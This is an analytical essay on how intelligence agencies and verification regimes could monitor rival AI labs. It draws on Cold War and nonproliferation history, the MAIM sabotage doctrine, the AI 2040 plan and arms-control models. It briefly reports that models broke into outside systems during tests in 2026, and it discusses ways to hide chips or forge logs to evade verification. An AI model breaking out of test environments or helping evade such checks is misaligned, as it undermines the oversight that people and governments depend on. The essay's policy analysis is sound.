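American officials had trouble believing in the explosion because they didn't think their own waste could explode. In January 1978 the Energy Department told Congress that its safety analysts could not conceive of a credible accident of this kind. The department had no concrete information about Soviet waste storage in the 1950s but assumed it had been broadly similar to American practice. *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978), a secret CIA memorandum to the agency's director, called a massive waste explosion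 "a scientifically incredible event" and dismissed most of its own source reports as exaggerated hearsay.

In *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster*, Soran and Stillman (1982), working at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, reconstructed the Soviet plant from its American counterpart at Hanford. They blamed the contamination on years of dirty cooling water, chimney gases and careless waste disposal, and thought a series of minor incidents, inflated by rumour, more likely than a disaster. They allowed that chemicals in a dried-up waste pond might have exploded. They were right that the river was polluted, but wrong to doubt that there had been a disaster.

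The Soviet government settled the matter in June 1989 by admitting that the tank had exploded. Officials said the fallout had covered a strip 105 kilometres long and that they had evacuated more than 10,000 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*. Eleven years earlier, visiting American nuclear regulators had asked about the accident several times, and Soviet officials had said they knew nothing of it.

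The historian Rabl (2012), in *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957*, argues instead that informants and aerial photographs had given the CIA a clear picture by 1960, and that the government kept quiet to protect the American nuclear industry. The 1978 memorandum partly supports this, since CIA staff advised in it against publishing anything during a heated debate about nuclear waste. But they had no obvious reason to mislead their own director, and they too refused to believe that waste had exploded. The CIA seems to have known fairly early that there had been an accident, but not which safety practice had failed.

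An American analyst could misjudge a Chinese AI lab by looking for a team and a published policy like Anthropic's. If the lab organises its testing differently, the analyst may conclude that it does none. The analyst may also assume that the lab has a precaution simply because every American lab does.

### Sverdlovsk: right, but unable to prove it

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a Soviet military site in the city of Sverdlovsk, and killed at least 68 people. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) uses declassified files to trace what American agencies knew. The first reports came that October from Soviet émigrés. The agencies already had satellite images and intercepts from the spring, but analysts didn't know to look closely at them until more detailed stories appeared in early 1980. They then found evidence of roadblocks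 and decontamination trucks around the compound, and of a visit to the city by the defence minister.

By March 1980, the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* had correctly blamed the outbreak on an accident at the military facility. It also found a "high probability" that the facility still had an active biological weapons programme. The State Department accepted that the accident involved weapons stocks, but disagreed that this proved current production.

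The Soviet government said people had eaten tainted meat, and the US government could not disprove this to outsiders. The CIA showed its evidence to Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons. Meselson doubted the sources, who were mostly repeating what Soviet doctors had told them. An American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk at the time reported seeing nothing unusual. In 1989 Meselson told the Senate that the evidence favoured the Soviet explanation.

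Meselson changed his mind after he gained access to the city. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992, and Meselson's team visited that year and the next. They examined tissue from the victims and mapped where people had been. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) reported that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running downwind from the facility, and that animals had died further along the same line. The team published this evidence, which any scientist could check, about 14 years after the American agencies had reached the same conclusion.

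The visits didn't settle the size of the release or its immediate cause. Meselson put the release at no more than a gram, while American weapons experts thought it must have been pounds. People who had worked in the Soviet programme later revealed that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter in a vent. Satellites could not have detected this ordinary lapse in safety practice, which killed dozens of people. Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in the region, said that even he had first received a false explanation.

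### Iraq: reading a rival through fear

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, had biological weapons and was making chemical ones. These judgements were wrong, as a presidential commission found in *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of its 2005 report.

The agencies had made the opposite mistake a decade earlier. In November 1990 they saw no coordinated Iraqi nuclear weapons programme and thought Iraq was unlikely to have a bomb before the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they discovered that Iraq had been much closer to one than almost anyone had expected. Analysts became determined not to be fooled again and began, in effect, to demand proof that Iraq had no weapons. Some treated evidence against their view as a sign that Iraq was hiding its weapons better.

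Their handling of some aluminium tubes shows how this worked. Most agencies thought the tubes were for enriching uranium. The tubes matched the size and material of those in ordinary rockets that Iraq had declared to international inspectors in 1996, but analysts dismissed the rocket explanation as a cover story. A result should raise suspicion only if the opposite result would lower it. In the Bayesian example, finding no records raises suspicion to 60% only because finding some would lower it to 20%. An analyst who becomes more suspicious either way is no longer learning from the evidence.

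Nearly all the information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological laboratories came from one source, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Intelligence officials had serious doubts about Curveball before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case to the United Nations, but nobody told Powell. His speech also included material from another source, whom officials had discredited as a fabricator almost a year earlier. The president's daily briefings made the problem worse, because repeated reports from the same source looked like confirmation.

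Better spying might not have solved the problem. Only a handful of Saddam Hussein's advisers knew about some of the decisions to stop work and destroy stocks, and the commission thought that doubts would have remained even if the United States had recruited one of them. The Nation's *Bush Threw Us a ‘Curveball’* points out that UN inspectors, who had extraordinary access before the invasion in March 2003, were not finding the weapons. But inspection evidence helps only if officials are willing to believe it, and the information about the rockets had been available since 1996.

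The commission did not think failure was inevitable. It accepted that suspecting Iraq was reasonable and found no evidence that political pressure had changed the judgements. It blamed poor checking of sources and a failure to admit how thin the evidence was. An agency that avoided those mistakes would do better on AI, but it might still have to give a president the honest but not very useful answer that it didn't know whether a Chinese lab tested its models.

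### When insiders know best

Insiders have sometimes revealed what outsiders could not see. According to the National Security Archive (2018), the CIA gained invaluable information about Soviet nuclear work in the mid-1950s by interviewing scientists and technicians from the Soviet bloc. One of them had witnessed a nuclear explosion in late 1955 that analysts later identified as the first Soviet test of a two-stage hydrogen bomb.

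The Soviet biological weapons programme is an even better example. The Reagan administration's accusations were too mild, as American officials learned from Ken Alibek, a defector and former deputy director of Biopreparat, which ran much of the work. Other former participants described how, from the early 1970s, Moscow had moved weapons research into civilian institutes and used genetic engineering to make germs resistant to antibiotics. After the Sverdlovsk accident, it had built a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, that could produce an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. The 1972 treaty banning such weapons had no inspectors, and the Soviet government was lying, so insiders were probably the only people who could have explained the whole system.

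They explained the weapons programme about 20 years after it began. Their explanation was still useful for dismantling it, but a warning about an AI model could be useless after about five months.

AI insiders may be quicker to speak, because an accident could harm them too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that people working on a secret training run might fear the result, and that the risk of exposure would discourage cheating. Several American researchers have already resigned and publicly criticised their employers. But passing secrets to a foreign intelligence service is a much bigger step, and could mean prison in either country.

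Deterrence can work even if spies usually fail. If a lab has a 10% chance of exposure, a penalty more than ten times the gain from a shortcut should be enough to deter it. But this calculation assumes that careful labs are safe from false accusations. Suppose a government punished every lab where its source found no test records. In the Bayesian example, it would punish 90% of careless labs and 60% of careful ones, so being careful would cut a lab's risk by only 30 percentage points. To deter shortcuts, the penalty would have to be more than three times the gain, and a careful lab would then expect to lose about twice that gain.

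Insiders deter cheating much better if they can produce evidence that others can check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends secure channels, including anonymous ones, through which people could report secret AI projects. It also suggests that world leaders publicly declare that taking part in such projects is a serious offence, even under orders. An engineer could then report a hidden project without becoming a spy, under rules that their own government had accepted.

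## Using espionage to back a threat of sabotage

A government that can spy on a rival's AI project can often damage it too. Some strategists conclude that states do not need an agreement. Each would watch the other and disable any project that looked too dangerous, and knowing this should deter both from starting one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) sets out the best-known version, mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, founder of the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. Also in 2025, CAIS AF, the centre's advocacy arm, urged the Trump administration to make deterrence one of three pillars of its AI policy.

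The name MAIM is a play on mutual assured destruction, under which neither nuclear superpower attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. MAIM depends much more on intelligence, because a state has to recognise a dangerous AI project before it succeeds, whereas a nuclear power only has to know that someone has attacked it.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a rival rushing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and use it to dominate other states. They think either danger could drive a state to sabotage the rival's project, and that sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers.

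### What a watcher would have to know

The argument rests on five premises. The first is that a state can detect a destabilising project early enough to act. It needs only a rough idea of the project's size. Suppose a project takes six months to get from its first visible sign to a dangerous model, and a government needs three months to check the intelligence, decide and act. Its spies then have three months to notice the sign. There might be no visible sign if the rival found a better algorithm and ran it on chips it already had, or spread the work over many ordinary data centres.

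The second premise is that the watcher can tell such a project from ordinary work. The same chips can answer customers' questions and train a new model, so the watcher needs to know what they are computing, and it has to be right nearly every time. Suppose one large project in 50 is dangerous, and the watcher flags 90% of the dangerous projects but also 5% of the ordinary ones. Only about 27% of its alarms would be genuine. For 90% of them to be genuine, it could flag no more than about one ordinary project in 500.

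Next, the watcher must be able to disable the project. This requires detailed, current knowledge of what the project depends on and whether the rival keeps copies of the work elsewhere. Even a successful attack may not delay the rival for long. If a country's stock of chips triples every year and an attack destroys 90% of it, new deliveries would restore the old total in about seven months, provided they kept to schedule. The rival could also move chips from other uses to its leading lab, and its researchers would still know what they had learned.

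The fourth premise is that sabotage won't start a wider war. To judge this, the watcher has to predict how foreign leaders would react to an attack on some of their most valuable technology. Small errors matter, because an attack that looks worthwhile at a 1% risk of nuclear war might be a terrible idea at 5%. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but it was already at war, so the attacks are not evidence that a state can hit a data centre without starting one. Hendrycks and colleagues would reduce the risk by having rivals make clear in advance how they would escalate, and by building data centres far from cities.

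Finally, each side must know all this about the other. A lab's government won't be deterred if it thinks nobody is watching or its networks are secure. But a state can hardly prove that it has access to a rival's systems without showing the rival what to fix. Keeping the access secret is also dangerous. As Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that an opponent had already compromised its systems.

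### Where is the red line?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, argued in April 2025 that MAIM would need changes to meet the conditions for deterrence. The institute's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats a world of mutual sabotage as one of four possible futures. The institute prefers one in which states jointly build the means to halt dangerous AI work.

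Much of the difficulty is deciding what would justify an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about AI systems that take over AI research and improve themselves very quickly. Labs are approaching that point gradually, so it doesn't provide a clear line. Rendall and colleagues note that AI agents already play a crucial part in the programming behind new AI, and a foreign government would struggle to say at what share of the work it should act. It may attack a fairly ordinary software company if it acts when AI does 50% of the work, but it may be too late if it waits until no human is involved.

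Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated some of these problems and suggested inspections, carried out partly by AI, that could confirm what a data centre was doing without exposing its secrets. Inspections would help with both unclear red lines and false alarms, but they require the rival's permission. If the rival grants it, the two sides already have something close to the agreement that the threat of sabotage was supposed to make unnecessary.

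A threat of sabotage isn't very credible until someone has established what intelligence would justify carrying it out. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes for the Washington think tank, considers what would happen if the United States or China neared artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people at a wide variety of tasks. It recommends tracking what goes into AGI and the performance thresholds that leading models cross, and rehearsing a scenario in which American officials consider when and how they might block a Chinese AGI project. But it also warns that AGI may not arrive at a distinct moment or observably. Stokes later said that American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, such as strikes on Chinese data centres, according to a South China Morning Post report quoted by ludditus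 in *Quick Luddite Notes*.

### Would the threat calm anyone down?

Even if the red line were clear, a government might cross it. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that states will race despite a high chance of catastrophe, because only the winner gets the prize while everyone shares the catastrophe, and losing looks worse than taking that risk. A leader who thinks this way might also accept the risk of losing some data centres.

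Fear of a rival's project could also push a state to attack too soon. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) include preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race, since a state that expects AGI to give its rival a decisive advantage has a reason to fight before the rival gets it. But they think carefully designed deterrence might be a better option than racing. James Fearon, a political scientist cited by Rendall and colleagues, doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures that protect nuclear forces. If Fearon is right, a state with nuclear weapons has much less reason to sabotage a rival. However, its leaders would have to believe this during a crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think that even unjustified worries could make them quick to attack.

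*To MAIM or Not to MAIM* calls the doctrine unrealistic and suggests making AI systems harder to disable. That would reduce the temptation to strike first, but it would also weaken MAIM, which works only while each side's projects stay vulnerable. Many of the measures that keep saboteurs out of a lab also stop thieves from copying its model weights, so excellent security would make a lab safer from theft but harder to deter.

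### A deal with sabotage behind it

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040*, a plan that keeps the threat of sabotage but adds an agreement. In its scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), written by a contributor to the plan, describes a scenario in which the United States and China trust each other no more than they do now. They trace existing chips, control the supply of new ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. Each country can also destroy the other's computing power if it is willing to lose its own in return, which the plan calls "mutually assured compute destruction". To keep the threat real, some of the newest data centres are within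 the rival's reach, with Chinese sites in Canada and American ones in Mongolia.

Fudenberg and Koh group this plan with MAIM because both use the threat of sabotage to sustain cooperation, but the two plans need very different intelligence. Under MAIM, spies have to find the dangerous project and work out what it is doing. Under the AI Futures plan, auditors are already on site, and spies mainly have to look for chips the other side has hidden.

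The group estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. If China hid the other 1.5% and used them to build the most dangerous military AI it could, the group calculates that it would take more than ten years to produce a runaway improvement in AI. The hidden project would still be substantial. ChinaTalk estimates China's computing power at 2.8 million H100s, and 1.5% of that is 42,000 chips. Running at 40% of full speed for 90 days, they could carry out a training run of about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations. The safety margin shrinks as algorithms improve. Astral Codex Ten accepts that once someone can train a dangerous AI on the sort of computers a university owns, this kind of deal becomes impossible, because anyone could hide a few of them.

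Critics have concentrated on how the two governments would handle disagreements. In one episode of the scenario, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban this, but Chinese regulators think it is fine. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until they agree on a ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is hardly a procedure, and that neither country would leave its economy vulnerable to the other without knowing how they would settle a dispute. A member of the team behind the plan replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better proposal, and thought even a loose arrangement of openness and mutual threat was much better than none.

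That is a reasonable defence of having some deal, but it doesn't solve the problem of false alarms. *Is it Actually a Deal?* compares the plan with nuclear deterrence, in which radar stations can detect a missile launch and both sides know it. The AI equivalent of radar would be a panel of experts who often disagree. A government might also use its power to destroy computers for reasons unrelated to safety. If China came to depend on AI chips much less than the United States did, for example, it could gain from destroying both countries' supply.

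Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that a rival might seize data centres within its reach, or destroy them in a false alarm. Friedman also doubts that the two sides would agree on terms, because the plan attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington is especially unlikely to accept, while a deal that preserved a large American lead would look to Beijing like containment.

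### A fast lab that is also careful

Suppose a lab called Tarrow doubles its number of chips in six months and starts using its models to design their successors. It tests every model before staff can use it and keeps its experiments off the internet. It once paused a training run for three weeks because of a bad test result. A rival government can see the new chips, the power lines and the hiring, but none of the safety work.

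Under MAIM, the rival should warn Tarrow's government and, if the project continues, sabotage it. Seeing the safety work might not change this much. Careful work makes Tarrow less likely to lose control of a powerful system, but it also makes Tarrow's government more likely to end up with one it can use.

A simple calculation shows how little credit Tarrow might get for its care. Let r be the chance that a successful project ends in disaster, and let e be the rival's enmity, as in the Armstrong race model. A disaster costs the rival 1 and a controlled success by Tarrow costs it e, so the rival's expected loss if the project succeeds is

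r + e(1 − r).

The table compares a careless version of Tarrow, with a 50% chance of disaster, and a careful one, with a 10% chance.

| Rival's enmity, e | Expected loss, careless lab | Expected loss, careful lab |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At low enmity, Tarrow's precautions cut the rival's expected loss by more than half, and good evidence of them could prevent an attack. At an enmity of 0.8 they cut it by only 9%, and at 1 they make no difference. Under MAIM, precautions therefore do the least to prevent an attack when relations are worst, which is also when sabotage is most likely.

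Some of Tarrow's precautions may look threatening. A lab that disconnects its computers from the internet could be containing its models, but it could also be preparing for an attack or hiding military work. If it holds back a finished model for three months of testing, a foreign analyst may conclude that it is keeping its best model secret. The three-week halt might not be visible, since the chips could have been doing other jobs during it.

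An attack would probably make Tarrow less careful. Its government would want to make up the lost time, and tests are easy to cut from a schedule. The government might also move the lab to a guarded site where fewer outsiders could ask about safety. Covert interference could also leave faults in a model that Tarrow's tests weren't designed to find. The threat alone could have some of these effects, because a lab that expects sabotage has a reason to hide its work and get through the vulnerable period quickly.

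Meanwhile, a watcher that looks for size and speed might never notice a lab with a tenth of Tarrow's chips and no containment. The lab's models would be less capable, but they could still break into outside systems during a test, as American models did in 2026, and the watcher would have done nothing to prevent it.

A government could instead promise not to sabotage fast labs that were also careful. That would give Tarrow a good reason to keep testing, but the government would need to see the test records and believe them. A spy might steal a few, but Tarrow could supply all of them if the two governments agreed on who would read them and what else the readers would be allowed to see.

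## Verification and the secrets it exposes

Suppose the home government of Tarrow, the invented lab that is both fast and careful, signs an agreement with a rival government. Tarrow promises to test every model for dangerous abilities before its own staff use it, and to keep a dated log of each test. The lab has ten days to produce any log that inspectors request. If something looks wrong, a joint panel hears the lab's explanation before either government comments publicly.

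An agreement on verification gives a rival a promise to judge the lab against, agreed evidence and a right to ask for that evidence. Spies can't supply any of these. Voluntary openness provides some of this, and according to CISSM's *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), many supporters of binding arms control came to prefer it in the 1990s as a faster way to reduce nuclear dangers. But a lab that publishes its test results voluntarily can stop when the results get worse.

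*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on monitoring AI hardware, points out that a cheat who can blame every anomaly on a malfunction has little to fear, while an agreement that treats every technical bug as a violation will soon collapse. The two sides therefore need to agree beforehand on a procedure for disputes, with a series of steps that reveal progressively more and lead to a finding of either error or malice.

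### Treaties that protect spying

Some arms control treaties rely on each side's own intelligence gathering and protect it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, let the United States and the Soviet Union check compliance by national technical means, mainly satellites and listening posts. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or deliberately conceal things in ways that would impede verification. The ban on concealment did not require either side to change its existing construction practices, even if they kept some work out of view.

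Later treaties went further. SALT II, signed in 1979, banned encrypting radio signals from missile tests where this would hamper verification. Under the 1987 INF Treaty, which abolished ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, the United States could ask the Soviet Union to open the roofs over certain mobile missiles that were still permitted. The Soviet Union then had six hours to display the missiles to American satellites.

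A similar clause for AI could forbid a country from disguising the cooling units on a data centre or jamming the satellites that photograph them. It probably wouldn't protect hackers. The 1972 treaty covered only collection consistent with international law, and no government is likely to sign away its right to throw intruders out of a lab's network. The clause would therefore protect the sources that show how big a lab is, but not those that might show how safely it works.

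### North Korea and Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, uses safeguards to try to ensure that states don't divert nuclear technology to military use (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). Two of its hardest cases show how inspectors and intelligence services can help each other.

In May 1992 North Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it had separated plutonium, a bomb material, only once, in 1990, producing about 90 grams. Separated plutonium slowly produces americium, so the ratio of the two shows when it was separated. The inspectors' samples pointed to several separations over several years. American satellite photographs then showed two undeclared sites that looked like stores for waste from plutonium separation. The agency asked to inspect them, and its board looked at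 the photographs in a closed session in February 1993. North Korea refused access, and in March it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Neither the samples nor the photographs would have been enough alone. The samples showed that the declaration was false but not where to look, and the photographs could have shown any two buildings. Because the country had agreed to inspections, its refusal was also evidence. The agreement did not stop North Korea from building a bomb, which it tested in 2006.

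IAEA inspectors can date plutonium from its radioactive decay, but inspectors at AI labs would have no comparable physical check. Anyone can backdate an ordinary log file unless the lab has committed to its contents earlier, for example by depositing a cryptographic fingerprint of each log on the day it is made.

In August 2002, an exile group revealed a hidden uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, Iran, and inspectors visited the following February. Their swabs picked up traces of highly enriched uranium. Iran said the traces came from second-hand equipment bought abroad, and by 2005 comparisons with parts from Pakistan had largely supported this. Inspection had cleared Iran of at least one charge, which espionage rarely does.

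Other evidence was harder to use. From 2005 the United States gave the International Atomic Energy Agency documents about supposed Iranian work on a warhead. Iran called them forgeries, and for years the agency could not give Iran copies of many of them because the governments that supplied them refused permission. In 2018 Israel stole part of Iran's nuclear archive and identified a warehouse in Tehran, where inspectors later found traces of uranium.

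The tips were useful, but they also made the IAEA look as if it was working for Iran's enemies. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Natanz and other sites that the agency had been inspecting, and Iran suspended its cooperation within weeks. The attackers had other ways to find Natanz, so the inspections may have helped them little. Still, a government deciding whether to admit foreigners to its main AI data centre will remember that sites open to inspectors were later bombed.

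### Why proof of compliance can be dangerous

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is states' fear that inspections thorough enough to rule out cheating would also expose their weaknesses. Fear of cheating can't be the whole explanation, they say, because a state could end that fear by letting inspectors look everywhere.

In their model, one state might secretly arm and another watches it. A secret effort costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Success would leave the first state better off by G than if the deal had simply collapsed. If the effort fails, monitoring exposes it with probability τ. Either way the state can lose its share of S, the benefit that the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war. Leaving out the discount for time, a deal can deter cheating if

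[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

If λ = 0.2, k = 0.5, S = 5 and the prize for cheating is G = 20, monitoring has to expose at least 62.5% of failed attempts. If G is only 10, the minimum falls to 12.5%, which satellites and spies might achieve without inspectors.

Monitoring also has an upper limit. The more the watcher sees, the better it would do in a war or an arms race, and beyond some point it would rather exploit what it has learned than keep its word. If that limit is 50% and deterring cheating requires 62.5%, no inspection system is acceptable to both sides. If inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because both sides would see any cheating at once and neither would be worse off than without the deal.

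In the 1990s, American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as a sign of hidden weapons. But the United States was also trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, so inspectors investigating the weapons would also learn how he was protected. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved that office, Saddam's palaces or similar sites. Refusing an inspection is evidence of a violation only if there is no other good reason to refuse, and a lab with valuable trade secrets always has one.

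States have been as anxious to hide weakness as strength. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces because they would expose what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". The great powers did limit large warships, and they needed no inspectors because these ships took years to build and were very hard to hide.

Negotiators can sometimes reduce the secrets that verification exposes, as they did for the INF Treaty. The United States at first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in American factories and decided that it couldn't accept that. From 1986 it worked on a narrower plan, with permanent monitoring of one missile factory and a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones. According to *If you can't trust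 then verify*, American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian factory, X-raying every container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russians checked a plant in Utah. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both sides thought the remaining risk was worth taking.

Not everyone accepts that secrets are the main problem. Trachtenberg argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025) that meaningful agreements are impossible because China and Russia want to upset the order that the United States wants to preserve. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the milder point that both sides have to be open to a deal before its enforcement is worth discussing. Coe and Vaynman would answer that even bitter rivals should prefer to reach the same balance of power without paying for an arms race. That answer is weaker for AI than for tanks,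 because a government that expects the winner to gain a permanent advantage doesn't think the race would end in the same balance.

### Silos, fermenters and data centres

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined 24 kinds of weapon and found that two features of a technology explain much of why states can inspect some technologies and not others. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. The second, integration, is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, and therefore how much else an inspector would see.

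| Technology | Can outsiders tell the two uses apart? | What else would inspectors see? | Result or forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | Yes, by the early 1970s | Little | Limits in 1972, checked without inspectors |
| Plants for nuclear fuel | No, the same plant can serve a reactor or a bomb | Little outside the nuclear industry | Intrusive IAEA inspections |
| Biotechnology since the 1950s | No | A great deal, including trade secrets | A ban in 1972, with no standing inspections |
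| AI data centres | The building, yes; the work on its chips, no | Commercial, intelligence and perhaps military work | Disputed |

Limits on missiles became easier to verify between the mid-1960s and the early 1970s. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles, but Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted inspections and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets looked different from them. Coe and Vaynman attribute the 1972 limits more to better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe point to a 1971 American intelligence estimate that stressed the physical differences between the rockets. Both changes probably helped, but they have different implications for AI, because governments can buy better satellites but can't count on data centres becoming easier to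 tell apart.

Talks on inspections for the 1972 ban on biological weapons eventually failed, partly because inspections could expose commercial secrets. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of commercial processes that have nothing to do with weapons. Disputes over export controls and defensive research also contributed to the failure.

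Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart. They include drones, cyber weapons and modern satellites. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times from 1978 to ban anti-satellite weapons, but a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too, because military and civilian systems may differ only in their code, and few states would let a rival read that code.

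AI was not among their 24 technologies, and they were thinking of inspections of algorithms, which are much harder to watch than data centres. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) places large AI computing clusters somewhere between silos and biotechnology. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a less hopeful assessment, describing computing power as much more dual-use than nuclear material or even DNA synthesis tools.

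A promise about safety is harder to check than a limit on size. From outside, Tarrow would look the same as a careless lab with the same chips. Inside, inspectors who read its test logs may come close to the secrets it most wants to keep. On both of Vaynman and Volpe's measures, safety practice looks harder to verify than the data centre where it takes place.

They suggest that states facing a dead zone could instead agree on rules for behaviour and judge compliance by visible effects. Under an AI agreement, for example, states could punish a country whose model breaks into a foreign hospital. This requires almost no inspection, but the response comes only after the damage, so it is not much use against the largest accidents.

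### How much checking is enough?

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, but the United States asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures, and the talks on a complete ban failed. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed such visits.

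Seismologists could not have determined that three inspections a year were too few and seven were enough. Suppose five of 50 unexplained tremors a year were secret tests. If inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test site, three visits would catch at least one test 28% of the time, and seven visits would do so 55% of the time. Better seismographs would improve both figures by helping inspectors choose where to go. Whether a 28% chance of exposure would deter Moscow, and whether Washington could accept a 72% chance of missing every test, are political judgements.

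Daley takes this argument from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. Science limits the range of reasonable answers, since instruments have known error rates and cheating has known costs, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. They can also exploit real uncertainty. A bomb exploded in a large enough underground cavity produces a much weaker seismic signal. Opponents of a test ban assumed this would be easy and treated the mere possibility as reason enough to reject the ban, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity unnoticed.

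Coe and Vaynman think domestic politics matters less than this suggests. In their view, the hawks on one side are hard to satisfy only because the other side has good reasons to refuse the access they demand. But the 1963 talks fit this view poorly, because Moscow had already accepted the principle of foreign inspectors on its territory, and a fourth visit in a year would probably not have exposed much more than the third.

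An agreement on AI would invite the same fight, this time over how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to detect, how quickly, and how reliably. A senator who opposed the agreement would only have to describe a way of cheating that nobody could rule out. Safety tests have no equivalent of the seismograph, because experts disagree about how much testing is enough to show that a model is safe, let alone how much evidence would prove that the testing took place.

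### How the problems feed each other

Daley's main argument is that these difficulties make each other worse in AI. He tests it on a deliberately demanding case in which the United States and China agree to declare in advance any training run above a certain amount of computation. Labs, cloud companies and data centres keep records that nobody can alter without leaving a trace, and a joint technical body compares these with lists of chips. If it finds a discrepancy, it can ask for managed access, an inspection whose scope the two sides negotiate so that inspectors see what they need and little else.

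The agreement only gives warning and doesn't limit what anyone builds. That warning is worth having if neither side expects a short lead to become permanent. If the leader does expect that, it has no reason to join, and Daley doesn't claim that verification could change its mind.

Better monitoring can make a deal harder to reach. Suppose China worries that the records will reveal how fast it could mobilise its chips in a crisis, and supplies less data. American analysts become less sure that China is complying, so they use AI to infer more from the remaining data, combining it with satellite images and information on hiring and power use. This confirms China's suspicion that harmless-looking records can reveal secrets, and AI systems in 2030 may infer even more from records kept today. Meanwhile, opponents in Congress point to the gaps in the data and demand stricter inspections, which China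 now has more reason to refuse.

This is plausible, but Daley doesn't estimate how strong each link is, and the history of the INF Treaty suggests that the spiral can reverse. American demands for access shrank once Americans considered having to grant the same access themselves. Reciprocity would also limit demands in an AI agreement between equals, but less so if the two sides had different things to hide. The United States probably has more to lose from a leak of training methods, and China from a full account of its chips and who uses them, so each might demand the kind of access that it could most safely grant.

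### Separating the signal from the secret

Daley's remedy is a requirement called "filterability". The system itself should separate the proof of compliance from everything around it, rather than rely on inspectors' promises to ignore whatever else they see. The inspected side should also be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on.

Leakage is how much a check reveals beyond the answer to its question, and yes-or-no answers can leak more than one might expect. Suppose inspectors may ask whether a training run exceeded any size they choose. If they know that it used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ operations, they can ask whether it exceeded 10²⁶, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, and then keep halving the remaining range. Ten such questions would fix the size to within about half a percent. An agreement that allowed only one question, about one named threshold, would prevent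 this, though electricity meter readings might still reveal the approximate size.

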